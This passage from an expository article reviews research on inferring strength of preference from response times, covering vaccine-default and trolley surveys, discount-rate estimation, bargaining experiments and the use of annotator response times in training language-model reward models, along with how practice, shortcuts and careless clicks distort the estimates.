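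Differences between questions cause the same problem. Benkert and colleagues repeat an example that Amos Tversky discussed in 1972. People choose quickly between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus a dollar, but slowly between Paris and Rome. The two Paris options differ little in value, but it is easy to see which is better. The baseline question cannot correct for this because it measures the person's speed, not the difficulty of the choice.

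Benkert and colleagues tried their method on an experiment about COVID-19 vaccination with about 600 people. The default was getting vaccinated for some people and not getting vaccinated for others, and a third group had no default. The researchers wanted to predict the third group's answers from those of the other two. They assumed that an indifferent person follows either default and takes equally long to do so. People who want the vaccine should then follow the vaccine default faster than that, and people who do not want it should follow the no-vaccine default faster. The researchers looked for the time at which the share of the first group who had followed their default by then and the same share of the second group add up to 100%.

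The method predicted that 33.8% would decline the vaccine without a default, and 33.5% did. Averaging the two default groups gave 32.3%, and a rival method gave 31.5%. With roughly 200 people per group, the 33.5% is uncertain by six or seven points either way, so all three predictions fit, and the method's closer match is only weak evidence that it predicts better.

Benkert and colleagues had more success predicting which groups would change their answers. In a survey of 1,200 people, 43% said it was acceptable to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, and 84% said it was acceptable to pull a lever that would kill one person instead of five. Groups with many slow "no" answers to the first case should have more people close to saying "yes", and so should show a larger gap between the cases. Benkert and colleagues used only the first case to predict which group in a pair,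 such as women and men, would show the larger gap. They made a prediction for eight of nine pairs, and all eight were right. But their condition for predicting a larger gap also requires that group to have at least as many "no" answers in total as the other. A group with more "no" answers has more people who could switch to "yes", so counting those answers might have worked nearly as well.

A third application tests whether extra income adds less happiness at higher incomes. Answers from 3,743 people were consistent with that pattern. The data also clearly failed a condition that would have proved the opposite, although the opposite could still be true when the condition fails.

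### Fitting dated payments

Economists often want a number, such as a discount rate, and not just a ranking. The framework that Echenique and colleagues published in 2025 gets one from a simple ratio. Code a choice of the left option as z = 1 and of the right option as z = −1, and divide the average choice by the average time. In the drift diffusion model with a neutral start, the formulas given earlier imply

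average z / average t = tanh(av/σ²) / [(a/v) tanh(av/σ²)] = v/a.

The complicated part cancels, and the ratio is proportional to the strength of preference. Someone with a drift of 0.5 towards the left option and a boundary of 1 chooses it 73% of the time and takes 0.92 on average, which gives (0.73 − 0.27)/0.92 = 0.5. To estimate preferences from many different questions, Echenique and colleagues choose the parameters that minimise the average of

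t·g²/2 − z·g,

where g is the ratio that the parameters predict for each question. For a single question, this is smallest when g equals the average choice divided by the average time. The method also works for some other models of how people decide. In the drift diffusion model with linear preferences, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to the number of choices.

Echenique and colleagues applied the model to an experiment by Amasino and colleagues, in which people chose between a smaller amount today and $10 after a delay of between a day and a year. For each person, they fitted the model to 100 choices and used it to predict 40 others. It got 6% of these wrong on average, fewer than a model fitted to choices alone. People also looked more patient when the model used response times. Echenique and colleagues consider the new estimates more credible because they predict better, which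 is a reasonable argument but a limited one. The test questions were the same kind as those used for fitting, so a shortcut that a person used to answer both sets would improve the predictions even though it isn't part of her patience. Many of the questions were also easy, such as a dollar today or $10 tomorrow.

About 95% of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, which makes the fit look more exact than it was. Under the drift diffusion model, only about 80% should fall in that range, so the predicted spread was probably too wide.

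### A slow "no" in bargaining

People can use each other's response times too. In the experiments in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, a seller offered a voucher to a buyer. Only the buyer knew what the voucher was worth to her, which was between 0 and 100. If she rejected the first price, the seller made a second and final offer, but any gains from it were 20% smaller. If the first price is 40, a buyer who values the voucher at 60 gives up a gain of 20 by rejecting that price, while a buyer who values it at 50 gives up only 10. The buyer who values it at 60 should take longer to reject the offer, and a seller who notices this should lower the price less for her.

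Buyers did behave this way in every version of the experiment. In one version, 66 people then played the role of seller against recorded rejections, with the buyer's time shown on screen. Nobody told them what the time meant, yet 57 of them tended to ask slower buyers for more. They earned an average of 14.1 points after a rejection, compared with 11.6 for sellers in the original bargaining, who had not seen the times, but they had also had more practice, which may account for some of the gain.

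In the other version, 90 people bargained live. Sellers either saw a message as soon as the buyer had decided or had to wait until 11 seconds were up. Groups that began with visible times ignored them, but groups that switched from hidden to visible times in the second half used them, probably because the change in the instructions drew their attention to timing. Sellers in these groups earned 13.7 points after a rejection when times were visible, compared with 10.7 for sellers who could not see the times.

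Buyers who knew that sellers could see their times decided faster, as they should if a quick rejection brings a better second offer. But their times still revealed how much they valued the voucher. A buyer who hurries to imitate someone with a lower value is more likely to make a mistake. Sellers on eBay may also give away information through their response times. In millions of transactions, even experienced sellers accepted low offers slowly and high offers quickly. In a survey of 179 Americans who bargain, 44% said they pay attention to how long the other person takes.

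Delaying is easier than hurrying, since someone who has already decided can wait. A buyer who wants to hide her enthusiasm for a good price could therefore pause before accepting it. Such pauses would cause more trouble than hurrying for anyone who estimates preferences from response times.

### Training AI systems on human comparisons

Developers of language models ask people to pick the better of two answers. They then fit a reward model to these choices, usually with the same logit formula that economists use, and use the model to score new answers. A choice shows which answer someone preferred but not how strongly, and response times might provide that information.

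*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that faster choices reflect stronger preferences within a fairly uniform set of comparisons, such as those by one annotator. It ranks the comparisons in each set from fastest to slowest and fits a reward model that tries to reproduce both the choices and the ranking. An annotator who is slow at everything therefore doesn't distort the estimates. With simulated times, the method matched the performance of a model based on choices alone while using 61% to 83% as much data.

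Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on real response times from a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. They grouped the comparisons by annotator and by length, but the response times did not help. Annotators had also rated the answers on several criteria and explained their choices, so the recorded times included much besides choosing. When the researchers instead ranked comparisons by how far four annotators agreed, the reward model's score on a separate benchmark rose by 3 percentage points, so the method can evidently use a better measure of preference strength than these response times.

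In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) study annotators with different preferences. Suppose 75% of them slightly prefer answer A, with a drift of 0.5, and 25% strongly prefer B, with a drift of 2 towards it. With a boundary of 1, annotators choose A in about 55% of comparisons. But the average drift towards A is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.125, so they prefer B on average. The tea and coffee example has the same problem, except that preferences there vary between mornings instead of people. Choices of B are faster, with an average time of 0.68 compared with 0.92 for A, and the paper's method gives quick choices more weight. It recovers the average preference even if each annotator is anonymous and answers only once.

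The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which the researchers estimate from the response times. If boundaries differed, an impatient annotator would count as someone who cares more. In simulations that met this assumption, the method's error kept shrinking as data accumulated, while the choice-only method's error levelled off. The test on real data used 98 people's choices from Amasino and colleagues' experiment, with the names removed, and measured how well each method recovered the average weights on money and delay. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, both came close, with the new method at 0.998 and the choice-only method at about 0.994. The test involved no language models, and Echenique and colleagues say that the standard data sets for training them do not yet record response times.

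### How practice, shortcuts and disengagement distort the estimates

All these methods treat speed as a sign of strong preference, so they overestimate preference strength when people are fast for other reasons, most commonly practice. Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants were about 2.6 times as fast in the fifth round as in the first. If someone speeds up this much without changing her choices, the ratio of average choice to average time rises by the same factor, and she appears to care 2.6 times as much about the same lotteries. Lower caution has a similar effect. If her boundary falls from 1 to 0.71 with no change in drift, the ratio rises from 0.5 to about 0.7.

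If she speeds up equally on every question, the estimate of her discount rate may still be correct, because it depends on the relative weights of money and delay. The error is greater when the order of the questions is not random. If the questions about long delays come last, her quick answers to them make long delays look more important to her than they are. The comparison of tea and coffee can also fail. Someone who buys coffee in her first weeks at a new café and tea later will order tea faster partly because she has learned the menu.

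When someone chooses by a shortcut, her response times may be accurate evidence about the rule she uses but poor evidence about her preferences. Someone who always takes the lottery with the higher probability will seem to have a very strong preference for high probabilities and almost no interest in money. Her response times also stop rising near indifference. Konovalov and Krajbich's method of averaging over the slowest answers would then pick out questions where the probabilities were hard to compare or where she was distracted.

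Disengagement can distort estimates less than one might expect, depending on the method. Suppose 20% of answers to a question are random clicks that take 0.2 units of time, and the rest come from people with a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 1. A researcher who knows the boundary would estimate a drift of 0.39 from choices alone. The ratio of average choice to average time gives 0.47, which is closer to the true 0.5 because the random clicks add nothing to the average choice and little to the average time.

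Methods that give quick answers extra weight are more vulnerable to careless responses. Kaufmann and colleagues' ranking treats an annotator's fastest comparisons as her strongest preferences, including any she rushes through without reading towards the end of a shift. In the 2026 method, the boundary estimate depends heavily on the fastest answers, so a few nearly instant clicks could make everyone look less cautious than they are.

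Clicks that always land in the same place are worse than random ones. In the quick pattern in the table, coffee was at most 13 orders ahead. If the same counts came from a survey with tea always on the left, adding 15 instant clicks on the left would put tea ahead at every moment. The data would then pass the test for tea because of people who had not read the question. Swapping the positions at random would spread those clicks over both drinks.
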